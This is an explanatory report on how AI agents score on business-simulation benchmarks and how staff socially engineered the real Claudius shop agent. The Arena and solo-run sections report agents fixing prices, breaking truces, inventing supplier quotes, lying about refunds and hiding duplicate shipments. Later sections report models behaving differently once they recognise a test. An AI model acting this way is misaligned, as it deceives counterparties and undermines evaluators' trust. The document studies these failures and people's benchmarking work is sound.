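# AI agents' benchmark scores and their robustness in real use, from social engineering to independent testing

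## What does a benchmark score measure?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, that uses software tools to take actions over many steps, such as writing to a supplier, changing a price or paying a bill. Developers and researchers compare agents by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In one benchmark, models run competing vending machines for a simulated year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 finished with an average balance of $11,182, the highest of the three models that took part, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). In 2025, an Anthropic agent called Claudius ran a real vending machine at The Wall Street Journal. The newspaper's director of data journalism accused Claudius of breaking a fake company rule and demanded that it stop charging for goods. All the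 prices then dropped to zero, according to FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025).

These were different systems at different dates, so comparing them doesn't measure anything by itself. But the comparison raises the question of how agents can do well on capability tests and still be so easy to persuade to part with their stock, and how far we can rely on the test scores.

### The terms

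If a café owner gives a language model an email account, a payment card and a file for notes, and asks it to keep the shelves stocked, the model is acting as an agent. The software that supplies the account, card, notes and standing instructions is its harness, sometimes called a scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that any test of an agent tests the model and harness together. The harness can make a large difference to fraud losses. If it caps payments at $100, a scammer cannot get a $3,000 payment from the card, whichever model the agent uses.

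A benchmark gives every agent the same tasks and scores them by the same rules. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), for example, tests how a language model agent handles customer service. A second language model plays a customer who wants, say, to return a water bottle and exchange an office chair. The agent gets a written shop policy and tools for reading and changing the order database. When the conversation ends, a program marks the agent as passing if the database matches the one correct outcome and the agent gave the customer the required information, and as failing otherwise.

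Reliability means succeeding every time on the same task under ordinary conditions. A reliable agent at the café gets the Monday milk order right every Monday. Robustness means continuing to perform when conditions change or when someone is trying to cause a failure. A robust agent still gets the milk delivered after the dairy changes the date format on its invoices, and it does not pay a false invoice that a stranger sends in the dairy's name. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) uses "reliability" more broadly, to cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and its tests leave out deliberate attacks. The narrower sense is more useful here because an agent could get the milk order right for a year and then pay the first false invoice it receives.

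Social engineering means getting a target to act against the interest of the person it works for (its principal) through impersonation, false claims, urgency or appeals to trust. For example, a stranger might write to the café's agent claiming to be the owner's brother, stuck in a car park and short of $50. In prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a line at the foot of an invoice telling it to forward the owner's passwords, and the agent follows them as if they had come from its user. The brother's claim might well justify the payment if it were true, whereas the injected instruction can work without any justification.

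*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of social engineering against agents, tests social engineering separately from command injection. In its standard condition, the attacker can only send messages from outside the user's device and cannot alter the agent's instructions or plant text in its tools' output, so any harmful payment is the agent's own decision under pressure. When the attacker could also add injected commands to the conversation, the attack success rate (the share of scenarios that ended in the harmful action) rose for some models and fell for others. This is decent evidence that vulnerability to social engineering and vulnerability to injected commands are separate weaknesses.

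### Averages and adversaries

A benchmark score is usually an average, so it depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another. If the first task makes up three quarters of the work, the average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. If it makes up one quarter, the same agent scores 0.65.

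An adversary who wants the agent to fail looks for the task on which it does worst and brings only that one, so the relevant number becomes the minimum, 0.2. With only two tasks, the drop from the average is modest. But if an agent handles 990 of a thousand kinds of conversation perfectly and always fails at the other ten, its average is 99%, while its success rate against an attacker who has found one of the ten is zero. A set of ordinary customer requests would contain few or no conversations about invented compliance rules, so the average over that set barely measures how Claudius would respond to one. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

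Two agents with the same average score can also have different weak spots. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared language models' answers to multiple-choice questions in science and other academic subjects. On the larger of their two question sets, models that each got more than 60% right still gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions. These were exam questions rather than shop conversations, but a buyer comparing two agents with equal scores likewise can't learn from those scores which customers will outwit each agent.

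Averages can still be useful. A café that deals only with three suppliers it has known for years may reasonably go by the average. No tester can establish the true worst case, only report the worst they found, so a good result against attack is always provisional. Some failures also matter more than their frequency suggests. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still score well overall.

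### Whether the test fits its name

A further problem is whether a test measures what it is named for, which psychologists call construct validity. They needed the term for things like personality, which nobody can measure directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models, where it means the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the ability being tested.

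Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the benchmark, in which an agent runs a simulated shop, as a measure of the agent's ability to stay coherent and run a business profitably over a long period. The score is the money left at the end of the simulated year, averaged over five runs. This is a fair measure of profit but a much weaker measure of whether an agent can be left to run a shop unsupervised, since an agent can end the year well ahead and still have paid an impostor.

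The scoring rule can wrongly pass or fail an agent. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may pass a τ-bench task after issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the shop's policy forbids, because the final database is the same either way. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task on the benchmark's successor after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer. Sometimes the answer key itself is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

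Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review stops at 2024, before most current agent benchmarks appeared, and the reviewers agreed with one another only moderately. Still, the burden of proof seems to lie with anyone who concludes from an agent's bank balance in a benchmark that it can run a business.

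### One success or an unbroken run

Agents do not behave identically on every attempt, so a single run is partly luck. Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts, and they answer opposite needs. Let p be the agent's chance of succeeding at a given task on one attempt. If the attempts are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (one minus the chance that all of them fail). Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all k attempts succeed. The two are equal when k = 1. If an agent sometimes succeeds at a task and sometimes fails, its pass@k rises towards 100% as k grows, and its pass^k falls towards zero.

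Pass@k comes from research on code generation. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) tested a system that turns pseudocode, an informal sketch of a program, into working code. The system succeeded 25.6% of the time with its first translation and 44.7% of the time when it could try up to 100. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) adopted the measure and found that OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. Counting one success in 100 attempts makes sense for code, because automatic tests can harmlessly discard the programs that fail. A café can't discard a payment it has made to the wrong person, and Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for that sort of work, with customer service as their example.

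In practice nobody knows p, so testers run each task n times, count the c successes, and estimate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the published figure is the average over all tasks. If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts, the estimate of pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%. Squaring the observed 75% gives 56%, which is slightly too high. Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overestimates on average because it counts the same run more than once.

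Whether a model appears to have improved can depend on the measure. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on business tasks. The trained version did clearly better on single attempts, for instance 62% against 48% in banking support. With 20 attempts per task (pass@20), the two were almost indistinguishable, because the original could solve nearly everything the trained version could. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 480 tasks with eight attempts at each, sensibly reports pass@1 for the ranking, pass@8 as a rough ceiling and pass^8 for consistency.

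Repeated attempts can make the same agent look much less or much more reliable, depending on how success is counted. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding eight times in a row, and a 99.999999% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts.

The second example reverses the formula to count the attacker's successes. If customers deceive a shop's agent in 2% of conversations, the chance that none of 200 conversations includes a deception is 0.98^200, or a little under 2%. The chance of at least one deception is about 98%, and it passes 50% at the 35th conversation. To reduce the risk over 200 conversations to 50%, the owner would need an agent that customers deceive only about once in 290 conversations.

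### When attempts are not independent

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. These assumptions fail in different ways for real tasks and real attackers.

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on average has a 43% chance of completing eight jobs in a row if each job is a fresh random draw from the whole mix. But pass^8 measures how often an agent succeeds in all eight attempts at the *same* task, averaged over tasks, so it also depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If an agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest, its average is still 90%, but its pass^8 is about 58%. In Yao and colleagues' 2024 results, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if all the tasks had been equally difficult, but it was about 25%, presumably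 because GPT-4o passed some tasks every time and almost never passed others.

The same goes for the shop. Suppose half of all shops never meet a trickster, and in the other half customers deceive the agent in 4% of conversations. The average is still 2%, but the chance that a given shop is deceived at least once in 200 conversations drops from 98% to about 50%.

Attackers learn, however, which raises their chance of success over repeated tries. The simulated fraudsters in He and colleagues' study begin with small requests, work up to large ones, and change tactics after a refusal, for example from urgency to emotional pressure. Suppose an attacker starts with a 2% chance of success and gains two percentage points with each refusal, reaching 20% on the tenth try. The chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries is then about 69%, compared with 18% under the independent formula with a constant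 2%. These increments are invented, but it is hard to dispute that learning raises the success rate. Once a trick works, attackers can also use it against other customers. A 2% deception rate therefore describes an agent facing a particular set of attackers, and may not hold for others.

The margin of error is also easy to underestimate when an agent attempts each task several times. With M tasks and N attempts at each, the variance of the average score is (τ² + w/N) / M, where τ² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and w is the average of p(1 − p). More attempts at each task shrink only the w/N term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu got a standard error of 0.073, while treating all 400 attempts as separate tasks gave 0.025, about a third as large. Five runs of one simulated vending business are closer to five attempts at one task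 than to five tasks, so they give little idea of how the agent would do in a different shop.

### The conditions of the test

An agent's benchmark score can vary with the computing resources available to it, even when the task and the measure are well chosen. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical computer tasks, between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. The gap between the leading models in a ranking is often smaller than that.

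To interpret a score, a reader needs to know which tools the agent had (search, code execution, or none) and how much computation went into each answer, through longer reasoning or many parallel attempts. The reader also needs to know who ran the test, because a company that publishes a score for its own model has usually chosen the harness and settings as well.

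## How well do AI agents run a simulated business?

Vending-Bench 2 gives an agent $500, a vending machine in San Francisco and a simulated year to make as much money as it can. Andon Labs, which built the benchmark, runs the models itself, so the scores don't come from the models' developers.

According to Andon Labs' page on the benchmark, the agent searches the internet for wholesalers and orders from them by email. The goods go to a storage space, and the agent uses other tools to move them into the machine. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Card payments reach the agent's account within a day, but the agent has to collect cash from the machine. The agent pays $2 a day for the machine's spot, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

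Andon Labs drew on its experience with real vending machines to make the second version of the benchmark messier than the first. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or offer one deal and deliver another, and even the honest ones bargain hard. Trusted suppliers can go out of business, and customers can write at any time to demand refunds. Deliveries can arrive late or, as Epoch AI notes, fail.

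A run of *Vending-Bench 2* takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). No model can take in that much text at once, and the benchmark further limits the amount it can take in, called its context window. An unsigned online summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, puts the limit at 69,000 tokens, roughly a thousandth of a run, after which the software trims the older text. The agent has tools for notes and reminders, but it may lose any information it doesn't write down.

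The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, usually averaged over five runs. Unsold stock doesn't count. A dishonest supplier can therefore lower an agent's score only by the amount of money it takes. Claude Opus 4.8 sent far more money to fraudulent wholesalers than Opus 4.7 did, but the final balance doesn't show how much an agent lost to fraud rather than to bad pricing or an empty machine.

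### From collapsed runs to steady profits

Agents often failed in the first version of the test. In *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that failed. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or went into "meltdown" loops, long digressions from which they rarely recovered. Petersson found no clear link between when a run failed and when the agent's context window filled up.

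The best agents now keep going. Andon Labs reports that the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of decline, and find good prices by bargaining or by looking for better suppliers. These are some of the models that have held first place on Vending-Bench 2:

| Model | Developer | Average final balance | Margin | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | $5,478 | – | November 2025 |
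| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | $8,018 | ± $1,367 | February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 | ± $1,181 | spring 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 | ± $2,094 | July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 | ± $1,074 | September 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484 | – | November 2026 |

The last figure comes from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The best score has tripled in a year, and the improvement has been fairly steady.

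The order of neighbouring models is much less certain. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by $245, far less than either model's margin, so we can't tell from these runs which is better at running the business. Gemini 4 Carbon led Astra by $970, which is less than Astra's margin. Astra's lead of about $4,300 over Opus 5 is more convincing, but if the margins are standard errors, it is only about 1.8 times the standard error of the difference.

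Newer models are not always better at running a simulated business, even when they come from the same company. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 both earned less than Claude Opus 4.7. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $9,235 for Opus 5.5, about $1,900 less than Opus 5, and $5,422 for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 came twelfth in November with $9,628. xAI's Grok models, by contrast, improved from $35 with Grok 4.3, which lost nearly all its starting money, to $10,537 with Grok 4.7.

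Paying more for the model doesn't reliably help either. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, or 93% of Astra's balance, and a year of its running cost Andon Labs $104 in fees, against $810 for Astra and $476 for Opus 5.5. (Andon Labs gave each of its September models six runs instead of five.)

### Where the $11,182 belongs

Andon Labs lists Opus 5's $11,181.87 on the leaderboard for the single-player test, in which the agent has no rivals. Several news reports wrongly attributed the figure, rounded to $11,182, to a competitive test. Vending Times gave it as the highest balance in a competition between three models, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) also placed it in the competitive runs.

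The competition was a different benchmark, Vending-Bench Arena, and Opus 5 did not win it. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report by RuntimeWire, gives about $7,400 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. TechRepublic's article says Sol won, which is hard to reconcile with the $11,182 it gives for Opus 5.

Opus 5 set its record in a test that had no competitors to make truces with. It broke truces with competitors in the Arena, where it came second. The claim that it set a record by breaking truces mixes up the two tests.

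### How good would a person be?

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000 in the year. Epoch AI cites this estimate and concludes that even the top models achieve only a small fraction of what a skilled person could. Gemini 4 Carbon's balance is about 26% of the human estimate.

This conclusion goes further than the estimate supports. The $63,000 is a projection of what a strategy could earn, not an average from people who played the full year. Reaching it requires a net gain of about $171 a day from one machine. Unlike the simulation's designers, a player doesn't know how customers respond to prices and loses time and money finding out by trial and error. A person would also have to deal with the dishonest suppliers and stay attentive through thousands of messages.

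The estimate is reasonable evidence that the scores could be much higher, but weak evidence that an ordinary shopkeeper would beat the best agents. To establish that, Andon Labs would need to give people the same $500 and suppliers and see how much money they had at the end.

### Competition in the Arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, each agent runs its own vending machine at the same location. The agents can email one another, trade goods and send money, but each has its own score. They know their rivals are AI agents, but not which model is which, because they all use human pseudonyms. An agent can also report a rival to the management. According to TechRepublic, every report got the same automatic reply, that the management might or might not act, and no action followed.

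Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes how Sol undercut its rivals in the July competition. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

Each seller has an incentive to break the agreement by undercutting the others. At $2.15, each makes 65 cents a bottle and, if customers split evenly, gets a third of them. Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so a seller that charges $2.14 makes 64 cents a bottle and gets nearly all of them. Its profit almost triples until the others respond. Price agreements among human sellers are fragile for the same reason.

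Agents also invent quotes from competing suppliers, in solo runs as well. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 told a supplier that it was paying $1.00 for a soda elsewhere. It was paying $1.35, and its existing supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. The second supplier matched the false quote. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window at the time or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

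The misconduct has varied by model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) says that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview had formed price cartels, lied about having paid refunds, and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. The company found only price-fixing in Opus 4.8, and less of it than in those models.

Fable 5 then went back to the older habits. It told a supplier about a nonexistent lower quote and planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer whose supplies it would control. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it was also the only model to start price-fixing in five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Five games is a small sample, and Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude. In the company's other internal simulations, Fable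 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about one time in ten, so the evidence for a real difference is suggestive but not strong.

Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. It broke 11 truces, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but it later proposed price floors. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes of hiding duplicate shipments from the suppliers who had sent them by mistake.

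### Does cheating pay?

An agent saves money on an order when a supplier matches a false quote, but it is much less clear that misconduct wins games. Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games, while Sol paid $655 and finished first. If Sol's total also covers six games, it paid about $109 a game, or only 1.5% of its final balance. The money Opus 5 saved by ignoring its customers was not enough to catch up with Sol.

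Fable 5 started every cartel in its games and finished last, behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. On the single-player test, GPT-6 Astra reached a balance of $15,515 and, according to Andon Labs, never lied. GPT-6 Sol came close to that balance and won three of its four Arena games, but it lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for. So a buyer can't tell from an agent's balance whether it dealt honestly.

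### The objection that it was only a game

Andon Labs tells the agent to maximise profit and says it will be judged only on its final bank balance. A critic can fairly object that the agents did as they were told. People lie when they play the board game Diplomacy, but few would take this as evidence that they would forge an invoice at work.

The instructions surely explain some of the behaviour, but not why models given the same task behaved so differently. GPT-5.5 quoted real prices to its suppliers, while Opus 4.7 invented them. The instructions didn't ask for false quotes, any more than a café owner does by telling a new manager that only the takings matter. Diplomacy players have agreed to a game in which everybody lies, but the instructions contain no such agreement with suppliers or customers.

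Explicit rules might remove part of the problem. In the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which tests how AI models behave when they manage other AI models, a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour across the models tested, according to TechRepublic. The Vending-Bench 2 scores don't show whether an instruction not to lie to suppliers would do the same over a year of trading.

The harder objection is that the models often recognise the simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 speculated about what penalties the designers had programmed for collusion. When it declined to collude, it seemed to do so to avoid the consequences, whereas the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. In August 2026 Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' co-founder, still said it was unclear whether the models recognised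 that they were in an experiment, according to Vending Times.

Fable 5.2 almost certainly recognized the test. 新智元 relays Andon Labs' account that the model recalled the benchmark's paper, including that each product had a reference price, a base level of sales and a set sensitivity to price. This is a form of contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. Contamination normally raises concerns about inflated scores, but here it may have lowered the score. Fable 5.2 treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It placed small orders that did not qualify for wholesale prices, and paid about 40% more than other agents for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution, since the model also bargained weakly and lost track of things.

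Knowing that it is being tested can also change how honestly a model behaves. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. These results come from one task and a couple of days' work, and the author calls them tentative.

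Anthropic's own audits support this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

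An agent that suspects it is in a simulation could plausibly behave either worse or better than it would in a real business. If it thinks its customers aren't real, it has less reason to refund them, so the Arena may exaggerate how badly it would treat real ones. If it suspects that testers are watching how it treats customers, it has a reason to behave well, and the Arena would then make it look better than it is. An agent could also mistake a real shop for a simulation and refuse real refunds for the same reason. The Arena is good evidence that these models can lie for profit and sometimes do, but it gives a poor estimate of how often they would do so in a real business.

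### A simulated software company

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives agents the larger task of running NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by subscription, for 500 simulated days. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it holds at the end. If the cash falls below zero, the company goes bankrupt and the run ends.

The agent has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertisements, funding research and negotiating with large customers. It writes programs that call these tools and search a database of the company's records. Each of the 26 customer groups has its own tastes, which the agent has to infer from sales, cancellations and complaints on a simulated social network. A customer subscribes if the product's quality exceeds the minimum they will accept at its price.

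Competitors raise that minimum over time, partly in response to the agent. Each time they respond, customers' expectations rise by 20% to 50% of the agent's total improvement to its product. If the agent has improved quality by ten points, for example, expectations rise by two to five points. The task became much easier when the researchers removed the competitors.

They gave each of 16 models three runs at its highest reasoning effort, and ranked the models by their best run:

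| Model | Final cash in best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 |
| Fixed rules, no language model | $15.8 million | – |

Only the top three models ended their best run with more money than they started with. Across all 16 models, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Like pass@k, ranking by the best of three runs makes an erratic agent look more capable than it usually is. Sol made $11.3 million in one run but went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. An investor with only one company to hand over would care more about the risk of bankruptcy than about the agent's best run.

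The fixed rules beat every model. They kept prices and usage limits constant, concentrated advertising and product development on a few groups of customers, and adjusted computing capacity to recent use. This is a poor result for the agents, but the comparison is not quite even. The researchers searched through many versions of the rules and reported the best one, while each agent had three attempts and no earlier experience of NovaMind. The fixed rules are still a better yardstick than the researchers' loose estimate that a company could reach $2.2 billion, because the rules were actually run in the simulation. That estimate deserves the same caution as Andon Labs' $63,000.

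The harness also affected the results. In the main test, the researchers' own harness cleared the agent's history at the start of each simulated week, leaving only its instructions and a file of notes. When they ran Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and Sol in OpenAI's Codex, two harnesses designed for programming, both agents took far fewer steps a day and did worse.

On both CEO-Bench and Vending-Bench 2, current agents can run a simulated business at a profit but earn far less than they could. The agents' rankings differ between the two benchmarks. Opus 4.7 earned more than Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with the vending machine, but at NovaMind it finished its best run with $71,000, while they made millions. GPT-5.6 Sol did fairly well on both, at least in its best run.

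One likely reason is that the two businesses reward different skills. NovaMind's chief executive has to write code and find patterns in data, while the vending agent has to haggle by email. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu also criticise Vending-Bench because a language model plays the suppliers and may reward promises that no real wholesaler would believe. For NovaMind, they used explicit rules to decide almost everything. If they are right, agents earn some of their money in Vending-Bench 2 by talking a gullible supplier into a discount, and the false quotes would earn them less from a wholesaler who checked.

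Real customers have so far been harder to win than simulated ones. In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* had agents invent businesses and run them with real money. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that three leading models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money. The losses themselves mean little, because few new businesses of any kind make a profit in their first 77 hours. But the top-ranked agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, made no sales and had an average loss of $89, having spent the least on trying to sell anything.

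## What happened when people tried to deceive an AI shopkeeper?

Andon Labs opened its first real shop in early 2025, using software mostly copied from the original Vending-Bench. Co-founder Lukas Petersson says in *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, that replacing the simulated parts with real ones took about three days. The shop was in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and Anthropic called the experiment Project Vend. The customers were now real people who could write anything they liked to the agent on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and many wanted to see it misbehave.

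### Phase one

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Under its instructions, Claudius owned the shop, had to earn a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers. It also had an email tool for ordering from wholesalers, but its messages went only to Andon Labs. Staff there played the wholesalers without telling Claudius, and stocked the fridge for an hourly fee.

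Andon Labs had expected Claudius to study its sales and choose snacks accordingly. Instead, Claudius treated requests as orders. One employee asked, as a joke, for a cube of tungsten, a metal about as dense as gold, and soon others wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices for the cubes without finding out what they cost, and sold many at a loss. On a single day in April 2025 a run of cheap cubes cut the shop's net worth by 17%, according to Lewis-Kraus, in *What Is Claude?*

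Employees often got discounts by arguing for them. Claudius handed out discount codes on Slack, then let other people use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. Other employees lied. Lewis-Kraus reports that staff made up discount codes, and that one person got 100% off. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Logan Graham, who leads the team that stress-tests Anthropic's models, said a member of his team got $200 out of Claudius by saying that it had promised a discount earlier.

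Claudius also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. To break even on a discounted item that cost $3, the shop had to list it at $4. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Some of the losses involved no tricks or pleading, so a better defence against deception would not have prevented them. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells online for $15, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it also told customers to send their payments to an account that didn't exist.

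Claudius did, however, turn down orders for sensitive goods and attempts to get instructions for making harmful substances. Those requests look dangerous by themselves, but a shopkeeper can judge a harmless-looking request for a discount only by knowing what the item cost and whether the customer's story is true.

The strangest episode began on 31 March 2025, when Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real Andon employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed their contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the family in The Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius sent a series of emails to Anthropic's security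 staff. It returned to normal after working out that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting that never happened, in which the security staff explained that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was human.

Nobody was trying to cause this, and Anthropic says it doesn't know why it happened. The episode is relevant to the $200 discount because an agent whose notes contain invented meetings can't rely on them to check what it promised a customer last week.

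### Phase two

Anthropic published a second report, *Project Vend* (2025), in December. It had moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and had opened machines in New York and London. Claudius now had a database of its customers and orders, a web browser, reminders, and a stock list that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also send payment links to collect money before ordering. It still couldn't buy anything without a human, and Anthropic added no new defences against manipulation.

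One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to look up the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. It then quoted higher prices and later delivery dates, but both were more realistic. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. A separate agent called Clothius took over custom clothing and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit.

Anthropic and Andon Labs also added a CEO agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets. Claudius had to report to Seymour and get its approval for financial decisions. After Seymour was added, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of giveaways by half.

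Those figures make Seymour look more effective than it was. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but it approved about eight times as many, so it refused only about one in nine. Seymour also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A shop can cut its discounts sharply and still give away more money if refunds rise, because a 20% discount on a $10 item costs it $2, while a full refund costs it $10. Anthropic concludes that the business may have started making money in spite of its CEO.

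We also can't credit Seymour with the whole fall in discounts. Anthropic kept changing the model, tools and instructions, and says better instructions also helped curb discounts. Meanwhile, its employees were getting tired of asking for discounts.

### Why the supervisor didn't help more

Seymour and Claudius ran on the same model, and Anthropic says they shared many blind spots. Shared blind spots make a supervisor less useful. Suppose a shopkeeper accepts 20% of the false stories it hears, and a supervisor who reviews them also accepts 20%. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of the stories get past both. If they fall for exactly the same stories, 20% still get through, and the supervisor catches none of the shopkeeper's mistakes. Two copies of one model are presumably much closer to the second case, because a story that convinces one is likely to convince the other.

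The two agents also persuaded each other. Axel Backlund, Andon Labs' other co-founder, told Latent Space that Seymour would start out strict about margins. Claudius would reply that a customer was in a difficult situation, Seymour would agree to an exception, and after more such exchanges the two would hold the same view. This was a poor check on the customer's story, because Seymour was getting it from an agent that already favored granting the request.

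When nobody interrupted them, the conversations sometimes ran all night and ended in messages about "eternal transcendence". Petersson's explanation, which he called a hypothesis, is that both agents drifted back into being the helpful assistants they were trained to be as their own messages crowded out everything else in the conversation. When the interviewer asked whether other models would have behaved differently, he said he didn't know. The natural test would be to put a different company's model in Seymour's place with the same instructions, but neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs describes trying this.

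Clothius did better than Seymour, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because Clothius's job was clearly separate from Claudius's. This fits the explanation that copies of a model share blind spots. Splitting the work lets each agent concentrate on fewer things, and it doesn't depend on one copy catching another's mistakes.

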